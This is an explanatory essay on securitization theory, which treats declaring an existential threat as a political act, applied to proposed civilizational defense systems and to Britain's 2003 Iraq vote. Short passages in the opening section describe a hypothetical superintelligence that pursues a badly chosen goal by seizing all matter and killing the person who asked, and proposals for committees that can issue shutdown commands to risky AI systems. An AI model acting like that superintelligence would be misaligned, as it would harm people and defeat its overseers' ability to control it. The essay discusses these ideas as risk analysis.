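# Securitization theory and the power to declare an existential threat

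## Defense systems for civilization and the choice of their targets

A civilizational defense system is a standing organization or machine meant to detect and stop dangers to civilization as a whole. Parts of such systems already exist, such as the observatories that track asteroids, and writers on global catastrophe have proposed others with much wider powers. For every such system, somebody has to decide in advance what it will act against, and that decision can make a person, a company or a country a target. Securitization theory, a body of work in security studies, treats naming a threat to survival as a political act that can permit what ordinary rules forbid.

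### Existential risk and existential threat

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He called a risk "existential" only if it is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons does not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

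The phrase about potential widens the category a good deal. Bostrom, a philosopher, counts a permanent halt to technological development as an existential disaster even if human life goes on. In a 2013 article he reworded the definition to refer to potential for "desirable" future development, which leaves plenty of room to argue about what is desirable. The philosopher Toby Ord kept the emphasis on potential in his book *The Precipice* (2020), defining an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes and examines this definition. Others use narrower definitions. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), contrasts Bostrom's wording with that of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which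 covers only threats to the existence of the entire species.

Risk in Bostrom's sense depends on what people know at the time. He counts the first atomic detonation as the first man-made existential risk because there was some concern then that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but the people deciding whether to go ahead had to act on the knowledge they had.

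An existential threat, often confused with an existential risk, is something that a speaker presents as endangering the survival of a state, a people or humanity. A risk can exist without anyone announcing it, and a government can announce an existential threat where the risk is tiny or nil. A defense system needs both an estimate of the danger and someone with the authority to decide that the danger warrants a response.

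Discussions of what such a system should guard against often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI means, roughly, an AI system that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence means an AI system that far outdoes people at nearly all of it. Neither term has a definition that everyone accepts. Bostrom worried that the makers of a superintelligence might give it a badly chosen goal. If told to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked. An early security paper in the archives of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, raised the concern that if advanced AI fully automated military production, evenly matched rivals would feel pressure to strike first.

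These labels matter for a defense system's mandate. Critch and Krueger argue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that an AI system could become a source of existential risk without being generally intelligent or even reaching human level. If they are right, a defense system with authority only over "superintelligence" would have no authority over a less capable AI that could still kill everyone.

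### Three examples

The simplest case is a network of telescopes that searches for asteroids on a collision course with Earth, and a spacecraft that can push one aside. In 2002, Bostrom cited NASA's Near Earth Asteroid Tracking Program and the Space Guard Foundation as organizations already mapping asteroids. Because the target is an asteroid, defining the threat looks like a matter for astronomers, although the same spacecraft could also push an asteroid toward Earth.

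A pathogen surveillance network gathers reports from hospitals and laboratories to detect outbreaks. With emergency powers, it could also order quarantines or close a border. Bostrom favored more epidemiological monitoring, larger stocks of antidotes and rehearsals of emergency quarantine, partly because the same measures help against ordinary epidemics. Although the target is a microbe, the emergency powers restrict people, for example by preventing a traveler from going home or a town from opening its market.

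Critch and Krueger, who are AI researchers, describe something broader. Their "existential safety system" is any somewhat autonomous unit, made up of people, automated tools or both, that works mainly to protect public safety at a scale relevant to existential risk. It needn't involve AI at all, and they think that some government agencies might already qualify. They sketch four possible mandates:

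- Manufacturing oversight: the system monitors manufacturing capability worldwide and warns human authorities if some group or region might be gaining the ability to build a destructive technology easily.
- Technological forecasting: the system looks for hazardous advances on the horizon, so that authorities can prepare for them or head them off.
- Conflict prevention: the system monitors states, corporations and AI systems, and warns of potentially catastrophic conflicts between them. Critch and Krueger count peacekeeping and counterterrorism as work of this kind.
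- Shutdown issuance: the system takes part in sending shutdown commands to powerful automated systems that come to pose a substantial risk to the public.

They warn that a system that can monitor or affect public safety across the world could have great influence, and that people could misuse that influence by accident or on purpose.

Eric Drexler proposed a related idea earlier, in *Engines Of Creation* (1986). His "active shields" were automated defenses that would fight dangerous self-replicating machines much as white blood cells fight bacteria. Later in the book he extended the term to any automated or semiautomated system whose design lets it protect without threatening.

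### Four decisions

Whoever sets up a defense system for civilization has to decide what it protects, what counts as a threat, who applies that definition to a particular case, and what the system may then do. People can easily mistake these four decisions for a single one, because agreeing on one tends to feel like agreeing on the rest.

The targets of a defense system depend on what it protects, and "humanity" can be defined in more than one way. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord, who wants the word to include any new kinds of moral agents that people might one day give rise to. Under that definition, a defense system might have to protect some future AI systems, which it would not have to do if its purpose were only the survival of the human species. Bostrom's definition of existential risk counts permanent technological stagnation as a disaster, so a system that followed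 his wording would have grounds to act against a political movement strong enough to halt technology for good. This is an inference from his wording, and he does not recommend such action. Under the species-survival definition, the system would have no grounds to act against the same movement unless the movement also put lives at risk on an enormous scale.

A threat can be defined by what someone has done, what they intend, or merely what they are able to do. Critch and Krueger's manufacturing monitor detects ability, so it would raise a warning about a group that has hurt nobody. Bostrom went further in a hypothetical about advanced nanotechnology. He argued that if a state merely decides to develop such a hazardous technology without sufficient regulation, the rest of the world must treat the decision as an act of aggression. He wanted the world to respond this early because trial and error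 is useless against a disaster that leaves no one to learn from it. That reason is serious, but responding early also catches more people who would never have done any harm, and nobody can prove afterwards that they wouldn't have.

Somebody must then judge whether a particular laboratory or computer program fits the definition. Bostrom complained that review of physics experiments that could conceivably cause a catastrophe was ad hoc and often relied on researchers with a personal stake in going ahead. He suggested a public watchdog with authority to commission outside review beforehand. For powerful AI systems, Critch and Krueger suggest the possibility of a diverse committee in which any member has the authority to start a shutdown. This might catch a danger the majority had missed, but it would also let one member halt a useful system for political reasons.

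Drexler imagined taking people out of this step. His example was a space-based shield that would fire only at massive flights of missiles, no matter who launched them, with no general in day-to-day command. I doubt

 that this is an attack, an officer might say, and under such a design the doubt would change nothing. People would still have made the judgment, only earlier, when the engineers settled how many missiles make a massive flight.

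The definition also has to be more accurate when the system is allowed to do more. Suppose a network examines 10,000 harmless laboratories and wrongly flags one in a hundred. If it can only telephone them, a hundred directors each lose an hour, but if it can lock the doors, a hundred laboratories close for no reason. Most of Critch and Krueger's mandates end in a warning to human authorities, so errors would do fairly little harm. In Bostrom's nanotechnology case, by contrast, a coalition would first try to persuade a state that refused regulation, then pressure it, and finally use force if nothing else worked. He adds that the force should be no greater than necessary, and that the coalition might owe compensation to the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no responsibility for their leaders' actions.

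### One word in a laboratory treaty

Much depends on the wording of a defense system's mandate. Suppose a group of states sets up an inspection network to prevent pandemics, and the treaty authorizes the network to close any laboratory doing "dangerous" work on viruses. Every government signs, because none favors dangerous work. The inspectors then ask what "dangerous" means, and the drafters agree to replace it with a more exact word.

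Four laboratories lie within the network's reach. An army laboratory is engineering a virus as a weapon, with excellent containment and a license from its own government. A university laboratory, also licensed and with good containment, alters the genes of flu viruses to start work on vaccines early. A provincial hospital, also licensed, keeps samples from the last outbreak in an ordinary freezer. A start-up modifies viruses to treat cancer and contains them well, but its country has no licensing office.

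| Word that replaces "dangerous" | Laboratories the network closes | Who ends up judging |
|---|---|---|
| "hostile" | Army | Intelligence services, who look for evidence of intent |
| "unsafe" | Hospital | Biosafety inspectors |
| "unlicensed" | Start-up | National licensing offices |
| "genetic" | Army, university, start-up | Virologists |

The laboratories do the same things in every row. If the word is "unlicensed", the network cannot act against the weapons program, because the government that runs the program also issues the license. If the word is "genetic", the network stops both the weapon and the vaccine. None of the four words would make the network close the army laboratory, fix the hospital freezer and leave the university alone, which is probably what most of the signatories wanted.

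The choice of word also determines who judges whether it applies, as the last column shows. A government that trusts its licensing office and distrusts foreign intelligence services therefore has a reason unrelated to pandemics to prefer "unlicensed".

More careful drafting would help up to a point. The treaty could combine several tests or list particular viruses and procedures, but some dangers don't show up until the work is done. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control in mice, created a modified mousepox virus, which doesn't affect humans but killed all the mice it infected and half of those that had been vaccinated. The researchers' purpose was harmless, so a test of hostile intent would not have stopped them before or after the discovery. A test broad enough to stop them in advance would probably have stopped a lot of ordinary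 virology too.

The drafters can change the other nouns in the treaty just as easily. If they later replace "viruses" with "technologies", the network gains authority over an AI company that has never worked with viruses and had no reason to follow the negotiations.

### Control of the definition

Governments can foresee all this, which makes such systems hard to build. Critch and Krueger expect that any viable plan for a new existential safety system would face strong pressure to let geopolitically diverse parties share in governing it. If the parties can't agree, the system may never exist, and people would have to live with more risk or give up valuable activities that are too dangerous without a safeguard. A deadlock could therefore do great harm if the danger is real. Shared control doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Critch and Krueger warn that institutions working together can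 slide into groupthink, or collude and gain too much power over everyone else.

Drexler thought that the institutions in charge of his shields would need effective checks and balances, with purposes and methods open to public scrutiny. Lewis (2009), in an article on the consequences of self-replicating nanotechnology, quotes his later prediction that advancing technology will make terrorism easy to suppress and that "the great struggle will be to keep this power from suppressing too much more."

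Better sensors and more careful inspectors won't settle that struggle. Even if inspectors closed exactly the laboratories the treaty covers, the treaty could still cover the wrong ones. Who has the power to write the definition, and can the people it affects force a change once the system is running?

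## Securitization: how a declaration of threat licenses extraordinary measures

Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that something becomes a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". A government that makes such a declaration claims a special right to use whatever means it needs to block the danger, and it also decides how far that right extends. Wæver compared pressing a ruling elite for change under these conditions to playing a game against someone who can rewrite the rules at any time.

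Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea of securitization into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Critical Legal Thinking's *Securitization (Copenhagen School)* (2025) explains that other scholars call their group the Copenhagen School because Buzan and Wæver belonged to the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. In their theory, securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures, which are actions outside the rules that would otherwise bind whoever takes them.

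### Doing something by saying it

The theory borrows from J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who noticed that people use some sentences to perform actions. A groom who says "I do" at the altar is taking a step in getting married, and a person who says "I bet you ten pounds" is offering a bet. Philosophers call such utterances speech acts. A speech act can't be false in the way that a weather report can, but it can misfire, for example when a wedding guest with no authority to marry people pronounces the couple husband and wife.

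Wæver treated "security" as a speech act. When a state representative applies the word to a strike or a foreign army, the utterance itself allows the state to treat the matter in ways it otherwise may not.

Wæver accepts that some threats are real. If a foreign army crosses the border, he notes, the government will need enough military strength to resist it, whatever anybody says. Declaring the army an existential threat changes what the government may do about it. The effect of such a declaration is easiest to see when governments treat two dangers differently. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet since September 2001 governments have cited terrorism, not traffic, as grounds for suspending civil rights and going to war.

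### The parts of a securitization

Suppose a health minister tells parliament that a new fever will destroy the nation unless the army seals off a port city tonight. The minister is the securitizing actor, the person or body that makes the declaration. The nation is the referent object, the thing the actor presents as in danger and as having a claim to survive. Parliament is the audience, whose acceptance the minister needs before the measures become legitimate. Using soldiers to block the roads out of the port is the extraordinary measure, because the minister normally has no power to stop traffic.

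Some things, such as a chain of hotels, make poor referent objects because few parliaments would send the army to save them. The state is the usual choice, but speakers have also appealed to the survival of an industry, a religious community or an animal species. When they appeal to something larger than a state, such as humanity, Buzan and Wæver call it macrosecuritization. It is useful to ask exactly whose survival a speaker has in mind. An introductory chapter from E-International Relations gives the example of suicide bombing, which people often call a "global" threat although it worries some populations much more than others.

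Until parliament answers, the minister has made only a securitizing move, an attempt to have the fever treated as an existential threat. The move becomes securitization if the audience accepts it. For Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, the argument has to win enough acceptance that emergency measures would be legitimate, even if nobody takes them. If parliament agrees and the fever ends a few hours later, before any soldiers are deployed, the minister has still securitized it. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver that also requires "an intersubjective understanding", meaning one that members of a political community share.

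The 1998 book also places issues on a scale with three positions. A non-politicized issue is one that the state leaves alone and nobody debates, as when only a few doctors on one ward have noticed the fever. The issue is politicized once ministers are arguing over a vaccine budget. It then takes up public money and government time, and opponents can object through the usual procedures. It is securitized when the minister wins the right to bypass those procedures. Desecuritization is the return of an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary politics.

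Politicizing an issue and securitizing it both bring it more attention, but securitizing tends to shut down the argument that politicizing opens.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde listed several facilitating conditions that help a securitizing move succeed. The speech should follow a familiar plot, with a danger to survival, a point of no return and a possible way out. The speaker should hold a position of authority. The danger should involve something people already fear, such as tanks or poisoned water. The health minister meets all these conditions, but a nurse from the port with the same facts and a better speech would probably fail for lack of authority.

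McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (2008), criticized the school for leaving these conditions under-theorized. The list can help explain afterwards why the minister won, but it offers no way to predict whether a powerful speaker with a weak story will do better than a less powerful speaker with a more convincing one.

### The case for less security

Governments tend to assume that more security is always better, and so do many of their critics, who mostly ask for more of it on behalf of other people. Wæver thought this was a mistake. The word "security" has historically been tied to threats and state-led defense, and he saw no reason to treat every serious problem that way.

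Wæver also denied that insecurity is the opposite of security, because a threat dominates people's thinking in both. In his usage, people who face a threat have security if they have some response to it and insecurity if they have none. He wanted more of public life to be in a third condition, in which the subject doesn't come up at all, as between two neighboring countries that have stopped wondering whether one will invade the other.

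His main evidence came from Cold War Europe. The communist governments of the East feared their own societies, so they stretched the term "security" to cover economic matters and much of their citizens' contact with the West. Western governments had less to fear from within and used the word mostly for military threats. Anyone who wanted change in the East had to avoid provoking a declaration that would give the authorities a pretext to act against them. The Western politicians behind détente, the easing of relations between the two blocs, therefore tried to make Eastern rulers feel safer. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, talked of stabilizing the status quo to overcome it. Human rights negotiations became partly about where normal contact ended and interference began.

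In 1989, declaring a threat stopped working. During earlier crises, a ruling party would sacrifice its leader, and the successor would win back the elite by calling for order. This time, Wæver writes, no one wanted to take on that role and make the call. Early that year he had noted that the most interesting thing about a speech act is that it might fail, but he admits that he didn't draw the logical conclusion. He credits détente with softening the governments beforehand, but not with bringing them down.

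Wæver found the environment a harder case. Buzan had explained that activists might want the security label because the dangers could be enormous and the label gets people to act urgently. Wæver answered that environmental damage is generally unintentional, while the language of security developed around contests between hostile wills. Deterrence, for example, cannot prevent a drought. But some scholars, including Michael Albert, cited by Critical Legal Thinking, believe the climate crisis is dire enough to need this kind of mobilization.

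They have a point, because Wæver's history is mostly about governments that used security against their own citizens. It doesn't follow that a government would do comparable harm by treating a rising sea as an emergency. Duck of Minerva's *Do we need a theory of securitization?*, a contribution to an online forum, describes the theory as having a built-in political preference for handling the environment as the environment and religion as religion. Others can use Wæver's concepts without sharing his preference, but they will need moral criteria from elsewhere to tell a good declaration from a bad one.

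### Carl Schmitt and the exception

Wæver supported his account of elites with a passage from Thomas Hobbes, who gave the sovereign the right to judge both what endangers the peace and what to do about it. Other scholars have pointed to another source, Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Schmitt opened his *Political Theology* (1922) with the claim that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, the situation in which normal law stops applying. He reasoned that no law can describe every emergency in advance, so somebody has to decide when one has arrived and what it requires, and that person stands above the law while it lasts.

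Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, calls this doctrine executive unilateralism and also attributes it to the Copenhagen School. She draws on Michael Williams (2003), who found Schmitt's theory of sovereignty clearly present in securitization. On this reading, the actor is most effective because it can step outside binding rules and still count as acting legitimately. The resemblance is strong in Wæver's 1995 essay, where the state and its elites have the final say over the special right.

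The theory differs from Schmitt's in two large ways. Schmitt recommended this kind of power, whereas Wæver described it in the hope that people would use it less, so Critical Legal Thinking suggests reading the theory as an inversion of Schmitt. The 1998 book also gives more weight to the audience, which can refuse, while Schmitt's sovereign decides without asking for consent.

Floyd objects, more practically, that few securitizations today consist of an executive acting alone. A government can ask its legislature for new powers, and if it gets them, everything it does afterwards may be legal. It is then harder to say which rule the government has escaped.

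### Speaking and persuading

Austin distinguished what speakers do *in* saying something (the illocutionary act) from what they bring about *by* saying it (the perlocutionary act). A judge who says "I sentence you to five years" has sentenced the prisoner, even if everyone in the courtroom thinks the sentence unjust. A lawyer's closing speech, however, succeeds only if it persuades the jury. Much of the debate over securitization theory is about whether a minister who declares a threat is more like the judge or the lawyer.

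Wæver's essay likens a minister who declares a threat to a judge giving a ruling, because the utterance is itself the act. In the 1998 book, the minister makes an argument and an audience accepts it, which sounds more like a lawyer's role. Oren and Solomon's *WMD, WMD, WMD* (2014) describes this shift as probably unintended. Stritzel had already noticed that Buzan and Wæver used "speech act" and "process" as though they were synonyms.

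Thierry Balzacq (2005) argued that whether a securitizing move works depends on the context, the audience's psychological and cultural disposition, and the power that speaker and audience each bring to the exchange. Adam Côté (2016) gave the audience a still more active role, as people who answer back and can change what the speaker is proposing.

Both wanted to clarify who the audience is, which the founders had left vague. Léonard and Kaunert, in *Reconceptualizing the audience in securitization theory*, summarize the original theory as holding that a move succeeds once "the audience" has accepted it. Wertman and Kaunert, in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, quote a warning that researchers will struggle to choose between rival explanations until someone specifies the criteria. If the audience can be the cabinet in one study and the whole nation in the next, a researcher can nearly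 always find one that accepted the move.

Vuori, who defends Wæver's side, replies that the critics confuse persuasion, which changes what people believe, with securitization, which changes their rights and duties. Once the minister's move succeeds, a soldier has a duty to turn cars back and a driver has lost the right to pass, whatever either of them thinks about the fever. Vuori also wants to hold speakers responsible for what they do with the word, which is harder if the outcome is merely the product of context and mood.

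Austin's example of a bet suggests how an audience could matter even if Vuori is right. A bet takes effect only when someone accepts it, but that person doesn't have to share the other's belief and usually doesn't. An audience could likewise accept a declaration of threat without believing it, out of party loyalty, for example, or because the consequences of refusing have become too severe.

Oren and Solomon also try to defend the idea of securitization as a speech act without relying on persuasion. They studied the United States in 2002 and 2003, when officials repeated the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" so often that Senator Lincoln Chafee, a Republican, complained of a "steady drumbeat". Journalists and the public took it up, and it became the American word of the year for 2002, although its meaning had never been clear. On this account, people accepted the threat by repeating the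 phrase, which they could do without supporting an invasion. This is a plausible explanation of how a sense of danger spreads, but it explains much less about how a government gets permission to send troops.

### Britain's decision to invade Iraq

Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, divides the British audience in two. The general public could give Tony Blair's government "moral" support by agreeing that Iraq was a security issue. Parliament could give "formal" support for the extraordinary measure of going to war. Roe considers formal support more crucial. He describes two stages of securitization: identification, when the audience accepts that there is a threat, and mobilization, when it accepts the government's proposed response.

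People can accept that a threat exists and still reject the measures proposed against it, and many in Britain seem to have done so over Iraq. Polls before the invasion consistently found that a majority thought Iraq posed a threat to the country. Yet Strong (2012) writes that Blair overruled vociferous opposition from the public and members of his own party, and that over a million people marched against the war in London. The British Foreign Policy Group's *Public Attitudes to UK Military Interventionism* (2020) reports average support of 54% in YouGov polls between March and December 2003. Most of those months came after the invasion, so the average is a poor guide to how much support Blair had when he decided to invade.

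Parliament had its first chance to object on 26 February. TheyWorkForYou, a website that tracks votes in Parliament, records in *Iraq — Case for war is unproven* (2003) that 198 members voted for an amendment calling the case for war unproven and 392 voted against. By the eve of the final debate, according to DW's *Blair Fights for Political Life in House Vote*, 45,000 British troops were waiting in the Persian Gulf for the order to attack. The Conservative leader had already promised to support the war, so Blair could lose a large part of his own party and still win the vote.

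Blair opened the debate on 18 March with the speech *This is a tough choice, but it is also a stark one*, in which he said it was right for the House to debate the issue and pass judgment. Members were free to refuse, but by then refusing meant recalling an army, and Blair described the choice as one between standing British troops down and holding firm to the course already set.

MPs voted twice. The first vote was on an amendment that the case for war was not established, which lost by 217 to 396 (TheyWorkForYou, *Iraq — Case for war not established*, 2003). The second was on the government's motion, which called Iraq's weapons a threat to international peace and security and passed by 412 to 149 (TheyWorkForYou, *Iraq — Declaration of War*, 2003). The totals imply that more than sixty MPs who had just voted that the case was not established then either stayed away or voted for the war.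 Nobody had persuaded them that the case was established, but the government only needed them not to vote against its motion.

Other members did believe the claim. One of them, in UK Parliament's *Iraq*, the official record, told the House that it had to choose because "the evidence of weapons of mass destruction is there", which was false. Strong (2017), in *Public opinion, legitimacy and Tony Blair's war in Iraq*, concludes that Blair and his ministers didn't lie about what they believed, but that they were wrong and failed to disclose how weak their evidence was. Securitization theory would classify the vote the same way if the weapons had existed, since the government would have received the same approval.

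Roe's account has a weakness, because a British government could lawfully go to war without asking Parliament, and Blair needed the vote for political reasons. "Formal" therefore has to mean something like "given through a procedure in which the audience could have refused". With that meaning, the distinction holds. It also supports Floyd against the comparison with Schmitt, because Britain decided on the invasion, an extraordinary measure, by a vote after a debate.

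An audience can't accept or reject a declaration of threat that no one has made. The Bush administration sought support for the invasion of Iraq from both Britain and Germany, and *To Securitize or Not to Securitize* (2024), a conference paper, traces the different outcomes to the personal choices of Blair and of the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder. Blair presented Iraq as a threat that required war. Schröder chose not to, so German legislators had no such declaration from their chancellor to judge.

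### Threats and risks

Part of the case against Iraq concerned what its government might do one day, which sounds more like a risk than a threat. Olaf Corry (2012) argued that securitization theory needed to separate the two. In his account, a threat is a direct cause of harm, typically an enemy, and the response is to defend against it. A risk is a set of conditions that could lead to harm. Since there is no one to defeat, the response is precaution, which means changing those conditions and making whatever needs protection more resilient. Corry called this approach "riskification".

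If a militia threatens to blow up a dam above a town, the mayor asks for soldiers. If the dam's concrete is sixty years old and more and more houses are built on the flood plain, she asks for inspections and stricter building rules, and keeps asking for decades. The inspections may end up costing more than the soldiers would have, but they don't require anybody to suspend the town council.

Corry applied the idea to climate change. Corry thought governments were treating the climate as a risk to manage over the long term, so the fact that they took few emergency measures did not mean that an attempt to securitize it had failed.

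The line between a threat and a risky condition is hard to maintain, because almost any threat can be described as a condition that could lead to harm. A hostile government with a weapons program fits that description, and the precaution taken in 2003 was to invade Iraq. Bostrom's example of a state with unregulated nanotechnology fits it too, yet he wanted other countries to treat that state as an aggressor.

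A defender of Corry could reply that the category depends on how a government treats the matter. Once it has singled out an enemy and sent an army, it has treated the matter as a threat, whatever words it used. This reply keeps the two categories distinct, but people may have to wait for the government's response before they can tell which one it had in mind.

### Security by routine

Researchers around Didier Bigo, whose approach is known as the Paris School, argue that much of security, like most precaution, works through forms, databases and inspections. According to Oren and Solomon, Bigo argued in 2002 that immigration became a security issue through both politicians' speeches and the everyday administrative work of security professionals, such as profiling populations and controlling borders. Jef Huysmans (2011) called such practices "little security nothings", with examples such as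 programming algorithms, routinely collecting data and watching camera footage.

Suppose an airport officer holds a traveler in a side room for three hours because her name resembles one in a border database. The officer is following a procedure that follows from a setting in the database, and every step is legal. No minister has ever mentioned her or anyone like her. Although she was held because of somebody's idea of a threat, the Copenhagen School would call this ordinary administration, since nobody declared a threat or asked an audience for permission to break a rule.

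Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde gave a partial answer in their 1998 book. When a danger keeps coming back, societies build permanent institutions around it and stop repeating the argument. In the Netherlands, saying "dikes" is enough to claim priority, because everybody already accepts that the sea could flood the country. The airport database might likewise rest on an old declaration that people no longer notice.

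This explanation works if a declaration came first. But suppose police and visa offices begin sharing records to save time, and after ten years of seeing visa applicants in police files, officials have come to think of the applicants as dangerous. No one could point to a speech that started this change.

Copenhagen scholars can also object that the Paris School defines securitization too broadly. Wæver made a similar complaint about the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, who tied security to human needs in general, including survival and freedom. He wrote that a concept that includes everything loses its content. If routine surveillance is enough for securitization, then a camera that catches bad parking might qualify. The obvious way to exclude it is to ask whether anybody presents bad parking as a danger to survival, but that test makes speech part of the theory again. Oren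 and Solomon think the critics moved on from speech too quickly.

Each school's account is probably incomplete without the other's. A government sometimes publicly asks for permission to break the rules, as Wæver described, and Blair's request to Parliament came close to that. At other times officials adjust the rules gradually until they can do what they want without asking.

### When the threat definition is in software

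A civilizational defense system would operate mostly by routine, even if it began with a declaration. Suppose a group of states wants to stop anyone from building a weapon out of a virus. Their delegates debate for a week, agree that an engineered plague could end civilization, and authorize a monitoring network to hold any shipment of laboratory equipment that "indicates weapons work". Both schools would recognize this as securitization, because an audience has accepted that a referent object, civilization, is under threat.

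Engineers then write a program that scores every order from 0 to 100 and holds anything above 80. A year later, after a close call, they lower the limit to 70, and held shipments rise from 40 a month to 300. The network now treats many more people as possible attackers, though nobody gave a speech or voted on the change. The engineers didn't need anyone's acceptance, so in the Copenhagen School's terms the change had no audience.

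Wæver's defenders could say that the delegates' original vote covers it, just as the old consensus about the sea covers each new dike. That may be right if the delegates would have agreed to a cutoff of 70. But they accepted a phrase, not a number, and some might have accepted 80 but rejected 70. The problem is worse if the program learned its scoring from past cases and nobody wrote the rules down, because even the engineers may then be unable to explain why an order from a veterinary college scored 74.

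In Roe's terms, the delegates agreed to the mobilization once, and the program has done the identification ever since. British members of Parliament could at least vote on whether the case for war was established, and 217 voted that it was not. A delegate who thinks the case against the veterinary college has not been established gets a vote only if the treaty requires the engineers to bring changes in the limit back to the delegates. Without that rule, the college may well be the first outsider to learn of the change, when its centrifuge does not arrive.

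## When declaring an existential threat is justified

Securitization theory can explain how a health minister gets permission to seal off a port, but not whether she should have it. Some critics doubt that it could ever answer the second question. If an issue becomes a security threat because somebody successfully declares it one, the theory seems to offer no way to distinguish a real threat, such as a plague, from an imaginary one, such as an invasion from Mars.

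This objection confuses the claim that a danger exists with the claim that people should handle it by emergency means. In an example from Floyd's *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* (2024), Millville, an imaginary city of half a million people, is running out of water after two years of poor rains. Its government could repair leaking pipes, look for groundwater and teach people to use less. Or it could post soldiers at the reservoirs, turn off the taps for most of the week and send up drones to catch people breaking the water bans. The drought is equally bad either way. Securitization theory is about how the government gets from the first set of measures to the second, and a scholar can study that without doubting the drought.

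The facts matter again when we ask whether using soldiers and drones is right. In *Symposium introduction*, Floyd insists that only a real threat can justify breaking rules in this way.

### Floyd's criteria

Rita Floyd began developing a theory of just securitization in a 2011 article and set out the full version in *The Morality of Security* (2019). She adapted it from the just war tradition, a centuries-old debate about when a state may go to war and how it must fight. War and securitization both involve acts that most people would normally condemn. Her criteria are strict, and she accepts that no actual securitization may ever have met them.

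A government is justified in declaring an emergency only if there is a real existential threat, a danger that "with a sufficiently high probability" threatens the survival or essential character of something. The threat must be real on the available evidence, because certainty comes only with hindsight, but Floyd holds people culpable if they act on evidence that is too far from the facts. A democracy faces an existential threat if some of its citizens are trying to turn it into a dictatorship, even if nobody would be killed. A drought can also qualify, because the threat doesn't have to be intentional.

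Rataj objected in a master's thesis that the whole theory depends on this test, even though judging another party's capabilities and intentions is very uncertain. The mistaken evidence about Iraq's weapons seems to support her objection.

The thing under threat must also deserve protection. Human beings qualify in their own right, and anything else qualifies only if it serves human needs. To qualify, a state must meet a minimum of its people's basic needs and respect those of outsiders. A regime that starves one of its provinces therefore has no right to use emergency measures to save itself, even if it is days from collapse.

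Floyd's next condition, right intention, is that whoever declares the threat must sincerely intend to protect what they say is threatened. Critics of some illiberal states' responses to COVID-19 argued that the rulers mainly wanted more control over society. If Blair was sincere about Iraq, he could meet this condition and still fail the first one.

The emergency must also be proportionate, meaning that its expected good exceeds its expected harm. The only good that counts is protection from the declared threat. If Millville's water patrols also reduced burglary, the government couldn't count the reduction toward justifying the emergency.

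Finally, emergency measures must have a better chance of success than less harmful options. The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale, a contributor to the symposium, thought this would imply that the armed slave uprisings of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were unjustified, since they failed and had no reasonable prospect of success, though people now regard them as heroic. Floyd replied that the test is relative, so a rebellion with poor prospects can pass it if every less harmful option has even poorer prospects.

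Once an emergency has begun, the people running it must aim their measures only at the threat, do as little harm as they can, and respect a limited set of human rights. They may not, for example, use lethal force against a threat that isn't lethal. When the danger is over, they must end the emergency, preferably in public, and then repair relations enough to make another emergency less likely. If the emergency was unjust from the start, they must end it immediately.

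Floyd leaves out two conditions that many people would expect. The just war tradition requires a legitimate authority, but she drops this condition because she wants the theory to cover groups other than states. She also doesn't require the consent of an audience, because she thinks the other criteria stop leaders from declaring threats for their own benefit. The criminologist Ian Loader, another contributor, was most surprised that she left out audience consent.

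### From permission to duty

Under these criteria a government may declare an emergency but need not. In her later book, *The Duty to Secure* (2024), Floyd argues that securitization becomes a duty when ordinary measures have failed and the other conditions still hold. Until the government has tried ordinary measures, it can only predict that they will fail, and she thinks a prediction is too weak a basis for obliging it to securitize. She makes an exception when the evidence is already overwhelming, so a government facing incoming ballistic missiles doesn't have to try diplomacy first.

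The obvious objection to Floyd's position is that if an emergency is the best option, choosing a worse one must be wrong. The philosopher Kieran Oberman argues similarly that there is no such thing as an optional war. He holds that a just war is also required, unless it would impose greater burdens on people than they have a duty to bear. Floyd admits that her position is not easy to justify, but she defends it partly on practical grounds. A state might face ten threats and have the resources to treat only five as emergencies, and trying ordinary measures first would show which ones need that treatment.

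Floyd agrees with Oberman that a sacrifice can be great enough to cancel a duty, and borrows an illustration from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. If a stranger's thousand-dollar bill is about to blow off a bridge, you should step on it, but you have no duty to save it by falling to your death. This limit matters most when a state considers protecting people in other countries. In *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, Floyd (2024) calls a state's duty to people on its own territory "overriding", provided that the other conditions hold.

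How long a government should try ordinary measures depends on how quickly it can tell whether they have failed. It can tell within days or weeks for dengue fever by tracking new infections, but it might need a year or eighteen months of data for carbon emissions, because a recession or a mild winter can look like progress.

### Damage to democratic politics

Claudia Aradau, a critic of security politics, thinks securitization is inherently harmful. Roe, in *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?* (2012), divides her case into process and outcome. The process fast-tracks decisions, and the outcome is categories of people whom everyone else regards as enemies. Huysmans makes a related argument about how emergencies demand speed that ordinary politics lacks. If they are right, good intentions won't help much. Aradau would rather escape from security altogether than write rules for it.

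Roe denies that either harm is inevitable. On process, he agrees with Floyd that legislatures usually remain involved. On outcome, he gives the example of a wave of burglaries by disaffected young people. The police could arrest the burglars, householders could put up fences and alarms, or the city could open youth centers that teach skills for a decent job. All three respond to the same danger, but the youth centers don't require anyone to treat the burglars as enemies.

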